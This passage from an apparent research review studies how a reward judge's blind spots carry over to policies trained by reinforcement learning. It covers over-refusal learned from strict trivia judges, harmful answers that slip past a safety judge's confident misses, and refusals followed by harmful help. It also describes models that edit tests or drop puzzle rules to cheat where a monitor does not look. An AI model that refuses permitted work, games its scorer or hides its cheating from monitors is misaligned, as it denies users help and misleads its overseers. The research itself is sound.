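Other copies of the judges' rejections show that the placement of the errors matters more than their number. A clear boundary between kinds of answer appears when the scorer rejects one kind and accepts similar ones. One copy rejected whole types of question but no questions about capitals. Policies trained on it refused about 70% of new questions overall, but at most 2% of the former-state capitals. The scrambled copy rejected as many right answers as the Mistral judge but used a hash to choose the questions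 effectively at random. By chance, it rejected seven or eight of the twelve former-state answers, but also at least half of the right answers about other capitals. Llama then lost 95% of the former-state capitals and 60% of the present-day ones, with no clear boundary between them. Qwen lost 32% and 4%, close to the result for random rejections.

### Refusing more than the judge rejects

The trained policies did not copy the judge question by question. Yue and Vance scored each untrained policy's right answers to the unseen capital questions with the judge that would train it. When the strict judges accepted a right answer about a former state, Llama refused the same question after training in 62% to 95% of cases, depending on the judge, and Qwen in 31% to 58%. Each percentage is based on only 20 to 69 answers, but the direction was the same for every judge.

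The strict OLMo judge rejected 46% of Llama's right answers about present-day capitals and 84% of those about former ones. The Llama policies trained with that judge refused 5% of questions about present-day capitals and 89% of those about former ones, so the gap between the two categories grew from 38 percentage points in the judge to 84 in the policies.

The reward partly explains the refusals. A policy that can recognise a question as being about a former state, but can't predict the judge's verdict on its answer, does best by treating all such questions alike. If the judge accepts fewer than half of its answers to them, refusing them all earns more on average. This explanation is incomplete, because at the key-matched threshold the Qwen judge rejected only 30% of Llama's right answers about unseen former states, yet Llama refused 42% of them. Yue and Vance also found that a simple rule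 based on expected reward could not explain the differences between judges.

A blind spot can also weaken when it transfers to the policy. In seven of eight combinations of judge and threshold, Qwen refused a smaller share of former-state capitals than its judge rejected. The scorer's error rate inside the region is therefore only a rough guide to the policy's.

The category a policy learns to refuse can also be wider than the one the experimenter has in mind. In an earlier test with little-known present-day places, policies trained by the strict Qwen judge refused 80% (Llama) and 61% (Qwen) of the capitals they had known. With random rejections, the figures were 63% and 17%. The refused category seems to have been closer to "capitals of anything that is not a familiar present-day country".

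As with capitals, the judges had rejected many right answers to questions of the form "In what country is X?", so Yue and Vance tested the saved policies on new questions of that type. Of the questions that Llama had almost always answered correctly before training, it refused 83% after training with a strict judge, 42% after training with random rejections, and 3% after training with the answer key. Qwen refused 52%, 27% and 4%, respectively. At the key-matched threshold, however, training with the judges led Llama to refuse no more of these questions than training with random rejections did.

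### The policy can still give the answers

The policies had stopped giving these answers but could still produce them. To check this, Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know" during generation. If the policy then produced another phrase such as "Unknown", they blocked that too, for up to five rounds. With these phrases blocked, Llama gave the right capital for 95% of the former states it had declined to answer about, and Qwen for 90%. Most answers were the same as before training.

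The same method also shows when training has done deeper damage. With the NQ-open answer key as the scorer, four of six Qwen runs ended up answering "I don't know" to every question. When forced to answer, those policies got only 4% of new questions right, compared with 26% for the untrained model.

### Errors the policy can see

Yue and Vance tested which mistakes in a scorer affect a policy's behaviour on questions that were never in training. They inserted several kinds of error by hand and divided each one's effect on new questions by its effect on training questions. A ratio of 0 means the policy learned the error only where it occurred, and a ratio of 1 means the error carried over in full to new questions.

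| Scorer's error | Pattern visible to the policy? | Carry-over |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards wrong answers chosen by a hash | No | 0.01 |
| Rejects right answers on a random half of each question type | No | about 0.03 |
| Rejects right answers on a scrambled list of questions | No | −0.05 |
| Rewards the particular wrong answers that one judge accepts | Barely | 0.09 |
| Rejects the right answers that a strict judge rejects | Partly | 0.17 to 0.27 |
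| Rewards wrong answers of five words or more | Yes | 0.67 |
| Rejects most right answers on eight question types | Yes | 0.77 to 0.87 |

In the hash condition, the scorer rewarded a fixed 35% of all wrong answers, chosen so that nothing in the text revealed which ones. After training, 83% to 85% of the policy's wrong answers on training questions were ones that earned a reward. On new questions the share was 35% to 36%, about what chance would give, so the policy had memorised the rewarded answers for individual training questions.

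On a new question, the policy has no access to the scorer and must rely on the question and its own candidate answers. If the rejected answers all concern former states, the policy can fit them all by learning to say "I don't know" when asked about a state that no longer exists. It already represents that distinction, and every rejected example pushes its weights in a similar direction. If a hash determines which answers are rejected, the examples share no feature that the updates can build on, so the policy can exploit the error only by learning each case separately.

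The two kinds of learning also differ in that memorising wrong answers took repetition and picking up blind spots did not. In runs that varied how often each question appeared, the share of wrong answers that earned a reward rose by 12 percentage points when questions appeared a second time, and by 24 to 28 points after they had appeared five times. Extra training steps without extra repetition added almost nothing. On TriviaQA, by contrast, policies that saw 3,840 questions once each picked up about as much of the Qwen judge's pattern of rejections as policies that saw 750 questions about five times each.

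A visible pattern must also be fairly consistent for refusal to spread much to new questions. Refusal of new questions of one type rose by 39 percentage points when the scorer rejected 80% of the right answers to that type, but by only 10 points when it rejected 50%. This again fits a reward of 0.5 for refusing, since at 50% the policy gains nothing on average by refusing the whole type.

Errors spread across all categories can still make a policy worse overall. The NQ-open answer key accepts only short reference strings, and it rejected 37% to 39% of right answers for every kind of question. Because the errors weren't concentrated in one category, Llama learned to refuse in general. It refused 70% of new questions and received slightly less reward than the untrained model. A table of carry-over ratios doesn't capture this because it measures whether particular errors reappear, not whether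 the overall refusal rate changes.

A scorer's knowledge of individual facts transfers to the policy about as poorly as its individual mistakes do. Policies trained with the answer key, or with Claude Sonnet as a judge, corrected only about one more answer per hundred new questions than policies trained without any outside knowledge. To train the latter, Yue and Vance sampled 32 answers from the untrained model and rewarded the majority answer if at least 20 agreed. Otherwise, they rewarded only "I don't know." Policies trained this way scored within 0.2 points of those trained with the answer key on a 100-point scale, averaged over six combinations of policy and dataset, and lost only about a tenth of the former-state capitals. The method worked less well for Qwen on TriviaQA, where the model often repeated the same wrong answer.

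Programming tests show a similar pattern. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied a set of tests that accepted some wrong programs because of faults specific to individual tasks. Gupta and Joshi's survey of 58 studies, *Checking the Checkers* (2026), reports that these faults inflated the training reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on new tasks by only 0.20. Gupta and Joshi conclude from the wider literature that the structure of a scorer's errors matters more than the error rate.

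### From refused capitals to harmful compliance

Most of the errors that spread in these runs were false rejections, which made the policies say too little. The nearest equivalent in safety training is overrefusal. For example, if a judge kept rejecting sound answers about medicines, the policy might refuse the whole subject. Harmful compliance would require false accepts.

Yue and Vance tested whether the sign of the error matters. They expected false rejections to carry over more than false accepts, but the measured difference was only 0.04 (95% interval −0.19 to 0.27). They conclude that visibility matters and sign does not. The interval is too wide to show that the two signs have equal effects, but it doesn't support the idea that false accepts are safer. Two other results suggest that false accepts can spread. Rewarding long wrong answers made answers to new questions longer in all eight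 runs. On NQ-open, policies also answered more often on new questions where only their own judge would have accepted a wrong answer. The particular wrong answers did not reappear, but the policies had learned which kinds of question were worth answering.

The low figure of 0.09 for one judge's rewarded wrong answers may therefore reflect the use of trivia questions more than false accepts in general. When a strict judge rejected one right answer to a question, it tended to reject the others too. Its false accepts depended more on the particular wrong answer, which gave the policy little to generalise from. A safety judge that accepted nearly anything about fraud, or nearly anything in cipher, would be making a highly visible error, most comparable to the rejections on whole question types, which carried over at 0.77 to 0.87. In the run by Khursheed and colleagues, a policy learned to comply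 with harmful requests written as maths problems, which fits that reading.

In an arithmetic experiment, false accepts did more lasting harm than false rejections, which seems at first to contradict the finding on the two types of error. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained small models on sums of decimal numbers and inserted systematic errors into an otherwise perfect scorer. False rejections mostly delayed learning. Even when the scorer rejected every correct answer written in English, the models found ways around it. Qwen3-1.7B switched to Chinese, and OLMo3-7B padded its answers with repeated words that caused errors in the language detector. When the scorer instead accepted any answer containing the word "python", the models learned to write code with made-up output, and accuracy fell almost to zero.

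The two results are compatible because in both tasks the policy moved towards whatever response the faulty scorer still rewarded. In the arithmetic task, the model could avoid a false rejection by giving the same correct answer in another form. In the trivia task, rewording "Rome" would rarely have satisfied the judge, but "I don't know" was always available and earned 0.5. Egashira and colleagues note that rejecting every answer in some domain would leave nothing to learn there. The trivia policy could still learn to refuse because the reward for refusal remained.

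This limits how far the capitals result applies to safety. A permissive or inverted safety scorer also gives the policy a higher-scoring alternative, harmful help, so the result is a reasonable guide to those two cases. A silent blind spot offers no such alternative, and Yue and Vance did not test one. Their prompt also told the policies that they could refuse, whereas a policy with strong safety training may almost never sample a harmful answer for the scorer to reward.

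The KL penalty is another reason for caution. Yue and Vance gave it a weight of 0.2, five times the weight in *DeepSeekMath*, which kept most answers close to those of the untrained model. Between 8% and 17% of answers to new questions changed with the penalty, compared with 22% to 94% without it. In two Llama runs with a lenient judge and no penalty, accuracy on new questions fell from about 75% to 39%. In another run without the penalty, a smaller model answered 590 of 718 new questions with the same invented sentence, because its judge accepted it. False accepts may therefore have stayed confined to their training questions partly because of the penalty, and they could spread in safety training with a much weaker one. The runs with hand-set verdicts all used the penalty, so they cannot show how far the refusals would have spread without it.

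Model size may matter as well. Yue and Vance repeated the main measurements in 446 runs with three smaller models. On TriviaQA questions where two judges disagreed, they measured how much more each policy refused the right answers that its own judge would reject. For Llama and Qwen at the strict threshold, this excess averaged 23 percentage points across pairs of judges. For Phi-4-mini and SmolLM3, each tested with one pair of judges, it was 6 and 5 points. They did not repeat the twelve-verdict experiment on the smaller models, and nobody has tried it on a much larger one.

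Yue and Vance began to move the experiment to a refusal task but stopped before training any model. Two untrained policies answered 1,200 harmless and 500 harmful requests from ten categories, and two judges scored the answers. The plan depended on the judges rejecting harmless answers mainly in certain categories, as they had with former states. But no category's rejection rate was more than 10 percentage points above the median, so training could not have shown whether a category-specific blind spot transfers. Even a successful version would have tested overrefusal first, because the plan concerned judges rejecting harmless answers.

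Other safety judges do make errors that cluster. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026) compared one grader's verdicts on answers with human labels. Violence accounted for 118 of the grader's 233 false alarms, and sexual content for 34 of the 76 harmful answers it missed. The pattern in wording was even clearer, with 63 of the 76 misses involving educational or explanatory framing, which a policy could easily learn to imitate. These are counts, not rates, so category size may explain part of the difference.

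Judges also differ by subject. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) found that six judges agreed fairly well on the safety of answers about violence and similar harms. But Claude Haiku 4.5 rated most answers about regulated advice and automated decisions unsafe, while the others did not. In *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), Google's ShieldGemma classifier flagged few answers about cyberattacks and financial crime but more about chemical weapons and explosives. Neither comparison establishes which verdicts were wrong, but both suggest that the spread in the abandoned refusal task could have been uneven.

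## A safety judge's confident misses during reinforcement learning

Yue and Vance gave up their refusal task before training any policy on it. Lee and colleagues trained policies on harmful requests and tracked a blind spot that their judge already had. They removed nothing from the judge and trained no policy against a judge that covers the blind spot, so their runs resemble a gap arm without a full arm and can't be used to calculate a transfer fraction. The runs do show whether the harm that a judge misses grows or shrinks during training, which seems to depend a good deal on how the researchers turned the judge's verdict into a reward.

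### A judge that returns only a probability

The judge was Jev, a commercial model that the company TypeSafe released in September 2026. Jev takes an input and a question with a fixed set of answers, and returns a probability for each answer. It writes no text. In *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, Almeida (2026) calls the training method "Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions". Calibrated means that answers given a probability of 90% should be right about 90% of the time.

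On average, Jev detects bad behaviour well. In *Just Ask Jev*, Guo and Deng (2026) tested it on ten kinds of failure, including jailbreaks, deception and privacy violations, without giving it training examples. Its median AUROC was 0.886, where AUROC is the chance of ranking a randomly chosen bad output above a randomly chosen good one. Jev is also cheap. The judge calls for one of Lee and colleagues' main training runs cost about two dollars.

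The researchers asked Jev whether an answer contained harmful content and took the probability of "true" as p. Jev's confidence is the larger of p and 1 − p. Teams that use such a judge often add a gate that accepts confident verdicts and sends uncertain ones to a slower, stronger judge. They set the gate at 0.93, the lowest threshold at which Jev's confident verdicts were at least 95% accurate on 100 human-labeled answers. Jev therefore confidently passes an answer when p is below 0.07. A confident miss is a harmful answer that passes this way and so never reaches the stronger judge.

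Before any training, Jev confidently passed 30 (11.2%) of the 267 harmful answers in WildGuardTest, a human-labeled set. Raising the threshold to 0.99 would have cut the misses to 1.9% of the harmful answers but sent 63% of all answers to the stronger judge. A newer version of Jev still had 29 confident misses on the same data.

This blind spot is harder to describe than a harm category or an attack style. For the blind spot about capitals of former states, Yue and Vance could list the affected questions before training. Here, whether an answer falls in the blind spot depends on the probability Jev gives it, and nobody knew in advance what the missed answers had in common. Two describable patterns appeared during training, one in health questions and one in answers that open with a refusal.

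### Training against Jev

Lee and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO for 300 steps, sampling eight answers to each of 32 prompts per step. Of the 12,000 prompts in the pool, 40% were harmful requests, 30% borderline requests and 30% ordinary instructions. An answer to a harmful request earned 1 minus Jev's probability that it was harmful. An answer to any other prompt earned 1 minus Jev's probability that it was a refusal, so a policy that refused everything would score badly on more than half of its training prompts. They ran each main condition twice, with different random seeds.

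The set-up differs from the capitals experiment in two ways. The KL penalty had a weight of 0.001 in the main runs, 1/200 of the weight Yue and Vance used, so the policies could drift much further. Each run also used each prompt at most once, so the policies could not memorise individual answers as Yue and Vance's did. If confident misses became more common late in training, the policy must have learned a more general habit.

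Two reference judges scored the training answers for measurement only. Qwen3Guard, an open safety classifier, scored all 76,800 answers in each run, and only its strictest label, "Unsafe", counted as harmful. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scored every answer to a harmful prompt. Metrics based on the training judge's scores can look good even as its misses accumulate. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) studied systems in which a verifier decides which outputs to accept, and reports that the apparent error rate stayed at 3% while the true rate fluctuated, reaching 32%.

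### The share and the amount of passed harm

Lee and colleagues use two measures of the harm that gets through. The gate-pass rate is the share of harmful answers that the training judge confidently passes, where a reference judge decides which answers are harmful. The passed-harm rate has the same answers on top but divides them by all answers to harmful prompts. The second is therefore the first multiplied by how common harmful answers are:

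$$\text{passed-harm rate} = \text{gate-pass rate} \times \frac{\text{harmful answers}}{\text{all answers to harmful prompts}}$$

The gate-pass rate and the passed-harm rate can move in opposite directions. In an invented example, a policy gives 1,000 answers to harmful prompts early in training. A reference judge finds 100 of them harmful, and the training judge had confidently passed 20 of those. Late in training, 20 of 1,000 answers are harmful, and the training judge had confidently passed 10. The gate-pass rate, the share of harmful answers that the training judge passed, has risen from 20% to 50%. The passed-harm rate, the share of all answers that were both harmful and passed, has fallen from 2% to 1%. Caught harm shrank faster than missed harm, so a larger share of the remaining harm is in the training judge's blind spot. The paper calls this concentration.

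Suppose instead that 60 of the late answers are harmful and the judge passed 40 of them. Total harm has still fallen, from 10% to 6%, so an ordinary safety test would show progress. But the passed-harm rate has doubled to 4%. This is called escape, because the policy now produces more of the harm that the judge misses. Training has made the policy worse inside the blind spot only when there is escape, but concentration can still leave the policy worse than training with a better judge would have.

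### Passed harm under the probability reward

The researchers compared the first 50 steps of each run with steps 150 to 299. The table shows Llama's results for four kinds of reward, as measured by Qwen3Guard, with two runs each on separate rows.

| Reward | Harmful answers | Gate-pass rate | Passed-harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev's probability | 10.3% → 3.0% | 14.3% → 18.1% | 1.48% → 0.54% |
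| | 13.9% → 4.0% | 12.5% → 32.1% | 1.74% → 1.30% |
| Jev's probability, plus helpfulness on other prompts | 7.7% → 3.0% | 16.1% → 15.2% | 1.25% → 0.47% |
| | 13.2% → 1.7% | 10.9% → 27.8% | 1.43% → 0.47% |
| Jev's verdict as yes or no | 17.1% → 16.5% | 14.1% → 23.9% | 2.41% → 3.93% |
| | 19.5% → 12.4% | 10.3% → 30.2% | 2.00% → 3.74% |
| WildGuard's probability | 8.8% → 0.4% | 3.1% → 55.2% | 0.27% → 0.21% |
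| | 10.1% → 0.6% | 1.5% → 33.0% | 0.16% → 0.21% |

Eleven runs used Jev's probability as the reward, covering both policies with and without a helpfulness score, plus three Llama runs with weaker or stronger training pressure. The passed-harm rate fell in all eleven, and the 95% interval for the change excluded zero in seven. With gpt-oss as the reference, the passed-harm rate fell in ten. The gate-pass rate rose in nine of the eleven under Qwen3Guard. This concentration varied a lot in strength between seeds. In the first Llama run in the table, passed harm fell almost as much as other harm (64% versus 72%). In the second, passed harm fell by only a quarter, while other harm fell by 78%.

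The runs with a helpfulness score partly test how pressure from other prompts affects the blind spot. The score rewarded useful answers on borderline and ordinary prompts but not on harmful ones, and this might have taught the policy to be obliging on harmful prompts too. Harmful responses that the judge passed still fell in all four runs, two on each policy.

Harm that passed Jev's gate fell from 1.48% to 0.54% in the main run, and there are at least two possible explanations. The policy may have learned to refuse from the harm that Jev catches, and this may have carried over to the harm it misses. Or Jev's scores may still have discouraged its confident misses, because an answer with p = 0.06 passes the gate but gets a lower reward than a refusal with p = 0.01. A full arm, with a judge that catches those answers, would not separate these explanations, but it would show how much further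 passed harm would have fallen without Jev's blind spot. It might have fallen to 0.5% or to almost nothing.

The changes in the table also leave out whatever the policies learned at the very start, because they are measured from policies that had already had some training. Runs with the same seed had the same starting weights and drew prompts in the same order, yet Qwen3Guard classified 7.7% of early answers as harmful in one seed-42 run and 17.1% in another. The policies had evidently changed a lot within the first 50 steps.

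### A yes/no reward from the same judge

Lee and colleagues then kept Jev and changed only the form of the reward. An answer to a harmful request earned 1 if p was below 0.5 and 0 otherwise. Passed harm on Llama rose by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points in the two runs, and both intervals excluded zero. It also rose in both runs under gpt-oss. In the second run, the share of harmful answers fell from 19.5% to 12.4% while passed harm nearly doubled, much like the invented case of escape above. Any refusal the policy learned on the harm that Jev caught did not carry over to the harm that Jev passed.

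The arithmetic of a single GRPO group suggests why the form of the reward matters. In a group of eight answers to one harmful request, seven might be refusals with p = 0.01 and one a confident miss with p = 0.06. The probability reward gives each refusal 0.99 and the miss 0.94. This gap is small, but the group's standard deviation is only about 0.017, so the miss gets an advantage of −2.65 and each refusal gets +0.38. These advantages would be the same if the miss had earned a reward of zero. Under the yes/no reward, all eight answers earn 1 and the group gives no training signal. The same judge therefore leaves a blind spot under the yes/no reward and almost none under the probability reward, provided that it still rates the missed answer as slightly more harmful than a refusal.

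Counts from the runs fit this. On Llama, 92% of the groups for harmful prompts received eight identical rewards under the yes/no reward, against 70% to 75% under the probability reward. *What Training Data Teaches RL Memory Agents* (2026) describes a more extreme case in question answering. With groups of four and a reward only for exact matches, the task reward was zero at every step, and switching to a graded measure of word overlap fixed this immediately. Lee and colleagues also found that the yes/no groups with differing rewards had a much wider spread, about 0.41 against 0.06. This probably matters less than it seems, since dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference.

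Groups without a training signal explain why harmful help that Jev passes might not decrease, but not why it increased. Other groups could have caused the increase. If Jev catches one of eight answers, the other seven all earn 1, so a confident miss among them is reinforced exactly as much as a refusal. The borderline and ordinary prompts, 60% of the pool, also penalised refusals throughout. Because harmful help that Jev passes loses no reward, this pressure to answer could shift the policy towards it. The blind spot could thus indirectly raise compliance above its starting level. This explanation remains a guess, because no run varied the pressure against refusal while keeping the yes/no reward.

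The evidence for the reward-form effect comes from two runs on one policy. The researchers did not train Qwen with Jev's verdict as a yes/no reward, but they did train both policies on yes/no verdicts from another judge, OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini. Passed harm then rose on Llama, though not significantly in either run, and fell on Qwen, also not significantly. On Qwen, 85% to 86% of the groups had no signal under those verdicts, about double the 40% under Jev's probability. There was still no escape, so a high share of groups without a signal is not enough to produce one.

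Standard safety tests would not have caught the problem. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, Llama complied with 28.7% before training and with 16.3% and 16.7% in the two runs trained with the yes/no reward. With the probability reward, it complied with 4.0% in one run and 15.3% in the other, so the worse run was close to the yes/no runs. Checkpoints within one run could differ even more. A Llama run trained on gpt-4o-mini's verdicts complied with 73% of the requests at step 100 and 1.7% at step 200. Lee and colleagues could not say whether the judge, the seed or both caused that collapse. Researchers who measured each arm only once could easily mistake such a swing for the effect of a blind spot.

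### A graded reward that did not prevent escape

Using a judge's probability as the reward, instead of a yes-or-no verdict, does not always prevent a policy from exploiting the judge's errors. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small Qwen models with GRPO on school maths problems. The reward was a judge's calibrated probability that the solution was correct. The judges read the problem and the solution but had no reference answer. With a 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, the smaller policy's accuracy on new problems fell from 33% to 25% over 150 steps, while the share of its solutions that the judge accepted rose from 57% to 91%. By the end, at least 66% of its solutions must have been wrong but accepted, more than the 57% accepted in total at the start.

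The accepted errors were mostly fluent solutions with a mistake somewhere. In one, every step was right except the last, where the policy added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31. A judge with 7 billion parameters gave that solution a score of 0.82. More accurate judges tended to be fooled less. Across twelve pairings of judge and policy, a judge's accuracy before training, measured by AUROC, had a correlation of −0.69 with how much it was eventually fooled. The best judge still ended up accepting about half of the wrong solutions.

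The two tasks give the policy different alternatives to exploiting the judge's errors. A model that can't solve a problem has no reliable way to earn the reward honestly, so its best option is to write a plausible solution, whereas a model can always refuse a harmful request and earn nearly the full reward from Jev. Wang also used smaller models and no KL penalty, so this comparison doesn't show which difference matters most.

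### Where the rise occurred

After training, Lee and colleagues split the harmful prompts by topic to see where passed harm had grown. They had gpt-4o-mini label each prompt as medical, mental health or other, and grouped the first two as health, which covered 479 of the 4,800 harmful prompts. Under the yes/no reward, passed harm on health prompts rose by 5.2 and 6.7 points in the two Llama runs. On the other prompts it rose by 1.1 and 1.2 points, and neither change was significant. The four other Llama runs in which gpt-4o-mini supplied some or all of the verdicts showed the same pattern.

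The rate rose faster on health prompts, but roughly two thirds of the overall increase came from other prompts. Health prompts made up only a tenth of the harmful prompts, so their 5.2-point rise added about 0.5 points to the total, while the 1.1-point rise on the other nine tenths added about 1.0. The increase is therefore hard to attribute only to a blind spot about health that passed into the policy.

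Results from the second reference judge, gpt-oss, do not confirm even the faster rise. The change on health prompts was positive in five of the six runs but significant in none. The early window of each run had only 54 to 59 harmful health prompts, and the researchers chose the split after they had the results.

Health is still a plausible place for a safety judge to be weak, because whether advice is harmful often depends on details that a yes/no question leaves out. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found a similar weakness in a related area, advice in regulated fields such as finance. They translated the same answers into five languages and asked each judge again whether they were safe. Chance-corrected agreement between a judge's own verdicts (1 is perfect) ranged from 0.09 to 0.58 for answers that gave such advice or made automated decisions, and from 0.37 to 0.80 for answers about violence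 and similar harms. One judge called every answer in the first group safe, so it has no meaningful agreement figure for that group. They trained no policy, so they did not test whether this kind of weakness transfers.

### Refusals followed by help

Two more Llama runs used the open classifier WildGuard instead of Jev as the source of both rewards, with its gate set at 0.99 by the same rule. Measured with Qwen3Guard, these runs produced the safest policies in the study, with at most 0.6% of late answers harmful and almost no change in passed harm.

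The results differed under gpt-oss, the other reference judge. Passed harm rose significantly in one run, from 0.95% to 2.01%, but the rise from 1.18% to 1.54% in the other run was not significant. Most of the answers behind the rise opened with a refusal and then supplied what the user had asked for. There were 310 such answers late in training, and Qwen3Guard labeled only 18 of them unsafe. On outside benchmarks, HarmBench compliance fell to 4.0% and 6.3%, but both policies ended with higher scores than the untrained model on StrongREJECT, which grades how much harmful help an answer gives (0.046 and 0.031, compared with 0.018).

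This is the study's closest example of a policy adopting a describable blind spot of its judge. A refusal at the start of an answer is a visible feature, and patterns of that kind carried over to new questions in the runs by Yue and Vance. WildGuard presumably gave these answers a low probability of harm because of how they began, but Lee and colleagues did not test this, for example by deleting the opening sentence and scoring the answers again. The evidence comes from one significant run and one reference judge, and nobody checked those answers by hand.

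It also suggests that the conclusion depends heavily on the choice of reference judge. An experimenter who used only Qwen3Guard as the reference would have concluded that WildGuard's blind spots did no harm.

### What people judged harmful

Two people labeled 200 answers from the last 50 steps of two Llama runs, both trained on Jev's probability with a stronger KL penalty than in the main runs. The sample included 60 answers that Jev had confidently passed and Qwen3Guard had marked as unsafe or controversial. Only 13.3% of these were harmful in the final labels (95% interval 5.0% to 23.3%). The passed-harm rate counts only answers that Qwen3Guard marked "Unsafe". Of the 60 answers, 18 had that label, and two of those 18 were harmful.

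The reference judge therefore overstated passed harm by a factor of seven to nine. Qwen3Guard estimated late passed harm at 1.04% and 1.09% of answers in those two runs. The human labels would bring it closer to 0.1%, but two answers out of 18 are very weak evidence for that correction. If the judge overstates by the same factor throughout training, the rises and falls it measures are still in the right direction. The audit can't confirm that the factor is constant, because every answer came from the end of a run. It also didn't cover the yes/no runs or the WildGuard runs, so no human has checked either case of apparent escape.

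Agreement between the two human annotators was also low, at 0.21 after correcting for chance, and the final label followed one designated annotator when they disagreed. They differed most on the answers that Jev passed and Qwen3Guard flagged. By the final label, 13.3% of those answers were harmful, but the figure rises to 33.3% if a harmful label from either annotator is enough. The whole sample contained ten confident misses by the final label, and none of them was labeled harmful by both annotators. Some of Jev's blind spot may therefore reflect a different threshold for harm rather than a failure to detect it. Training a policy against a judge with a different threshold would not mean the same thing as training it against one that misses fraud.

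Among the audited answers that both Jev and Qwen3Guard rated safe, people found only 0.1% harmful, after weighting the sample to match the full set of answers.

### Misses that other judges share

Other judges tend to miss the same answers, which limits how much a second judge can help. Lee and colleagues set the gates of two open classifiers so that each would send on as many uncertain verdicts as Jev. Of the 30 answers that Jev confidently missed, Llama-Guard-3 also confidently missed 15, where independent errors would have given about 3, and WildGuard missed 16.

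Larger models did little better on the ten misses from the human audit. gpt-4o-mini caught none of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each caught the same one. The researchers had also tried gpt-4o-mini as the stronger judge behind the gate during training. Within the uncertain band, it caught seven of the nine answers that people labeled harmful, but it also flagged 58.1% of the harmless ones. GPT-5.6 Sol caught eight of the nine and flagged 25.8%. A second judge can thus help where the first is unsure, though it causes some needless refusals, and the gate does not send it the confident misses.

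Judges also share errors outside safety. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared Jev with three language-model judges that graded essays, dialogue and chatbot replies on written criteria. On 84 of Jev's most confident errors, 96.0% of the other judges' verdicts repeated Jev's wrong answer, compared with an expected 50.3% if the errors had been independent. On the tests with several human raters, 62 of 72 such errors were again on items where the raters disagreed, so part of the overlap may come from unclear cases rather than from a failing that the models share.

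Judges from different companies can make errors as similar as those of judges from one company. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 300 pairs of answers from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset that also supplied some of the prompts for the Jev runs. The average correlation between the judges' errors, ρ, was 0.60. By the usual formula, n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), these n = 3 judges are equivalent to 3/2.2, or about 1.4, independent ones. Their majority vote was right 68.0% of the time, slightly less than their average individual accuracy of 71%.

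This makes the missing full arm harder to supply. If an experimenter tried to measure how Jev's confident misses affect a policy by training the comparison policy against a stronger commercial judge that misses nine of the same ten answers, both arms would have much the same blind spot. The two policies could then end up alike even if the blind spot had transferred completely. The full arm would need human labels or verdicts overwritten by rule, and people would first have to agree on which of these answers are harmful.

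## A monitor that catches one of three kinds of cheating

Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) defined their blind spot exactly in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, whereas nobody could describe in advance which harmful answers Jev would miss. They trained a model on arithmetic puzzles that allowed three kinds of cheating, and used a monitor, a program that flags unwanted behaviour, to penalise only one of them. This is the nearest parallel to removing an attack style, because all three kinds serve the same purpose and differ only in form. However, the monitor catches one kind of cheating and misses the other two, while the scorer in a gap arm would catch all but one attack style.

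### Three ways to cheat at a puzzle

The puzzles come from *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026). Each one gives the model a few numbers and a target, which it must reach using each number exactly once. For example, it can reach 98 from 44, 19 and 35 with the expression 44 + 19 + 35. The model receives one short Python file with the puzzle and a blank for the expression, and another with a test that checks the expression. It returns both files and earns the full reward if its version of the puzzle file passes its version of the test.

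| Kind of cheating | What the model changes | Flagged? | Share of answers before reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial test | Replaces the test with one that always passes | Yes | 2.0% |
| Dropped rule | Deletes the check that each number is used once | No | 1.6% |
| Changed puzzle | Swaps the numbers or target for easier ones | No | 0.8% |
| Other | Various | No | 0.4% |

At the start, the model cheated in 4.7% of its answers (the rounded rates for each kind of cheating add up to slightly more). An unflagged cheat earns 1, the same as a right answer, and an honest failure earns 0. The reward therefore favors cheating on puzzles the model can't solve, and doesn't distinguish cheating from a right answer on puzzles it can solve.

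The model, Qwen3-8B, doesn't normally learn to cheat at these puzzles. When Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models directly on this flawed reward, only two learned to cheat, and Qwen3-8B was not among them. The researchers then fine-tuned the remaining models on about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini, keeping every solution that passed its own test. About 1.2% of these were cheats, which o4-mini sometimes wrote when it couldn't find an answer. After this fine-tuning, reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-8B's cheating rate to a peak of 80% to 90%.

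Ward and colleagues copied the fine-tuning stage so that cheating would emerge more consistently. Their runs therefore show which kind of cheating grows once all kinds are present, but they don't show whether a model would discover them unaided. How often a policy must sample a flaw to learn it is a separate question.

### The penalty moved the cheating

Each run lasted 200 steps, with 16 answers per puzzle and no KL penalty. Penalising flagged answers eliminated trivial tests, but the dropped rule grew from 1.6% to about 26% of answers. The outcome was similar for every penalty size tried. This makes sense because the penalty affects only flagged answers, and nothing is flagged once the policy stops writing trivial tests.

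A developer who relied on the monitor would conclude that the cheating had stopped. Ward and colleagues ranked the trained models using only what such a developer could see, scoring each by its reward minus twice its rate of detected cheating. Excluding the models trained with their own method, described below, the top-ranked model cheated in 28% of its answers.

The penalised models also cheated on tasks outside their training. On LeetCode programming problems presented in the same two-file format, they wrote trivial tests in 0.4% of answers, compared with 19.2% for models trained without a monitor. But they copied the expected outputs of the visible tests into the program in 28.8% of answers, compared with 8.8% for the model before reinforcement learning and 31.2% for the unmonitored models. The puzzles offer no opportunity for this kind of cheating, so something broader than the dropped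 rule seems to have carried over. The 28.8% figure is rough, with a standard error of about 10 percentage points across three runs.

### Missed by the monitor or freed from a rival

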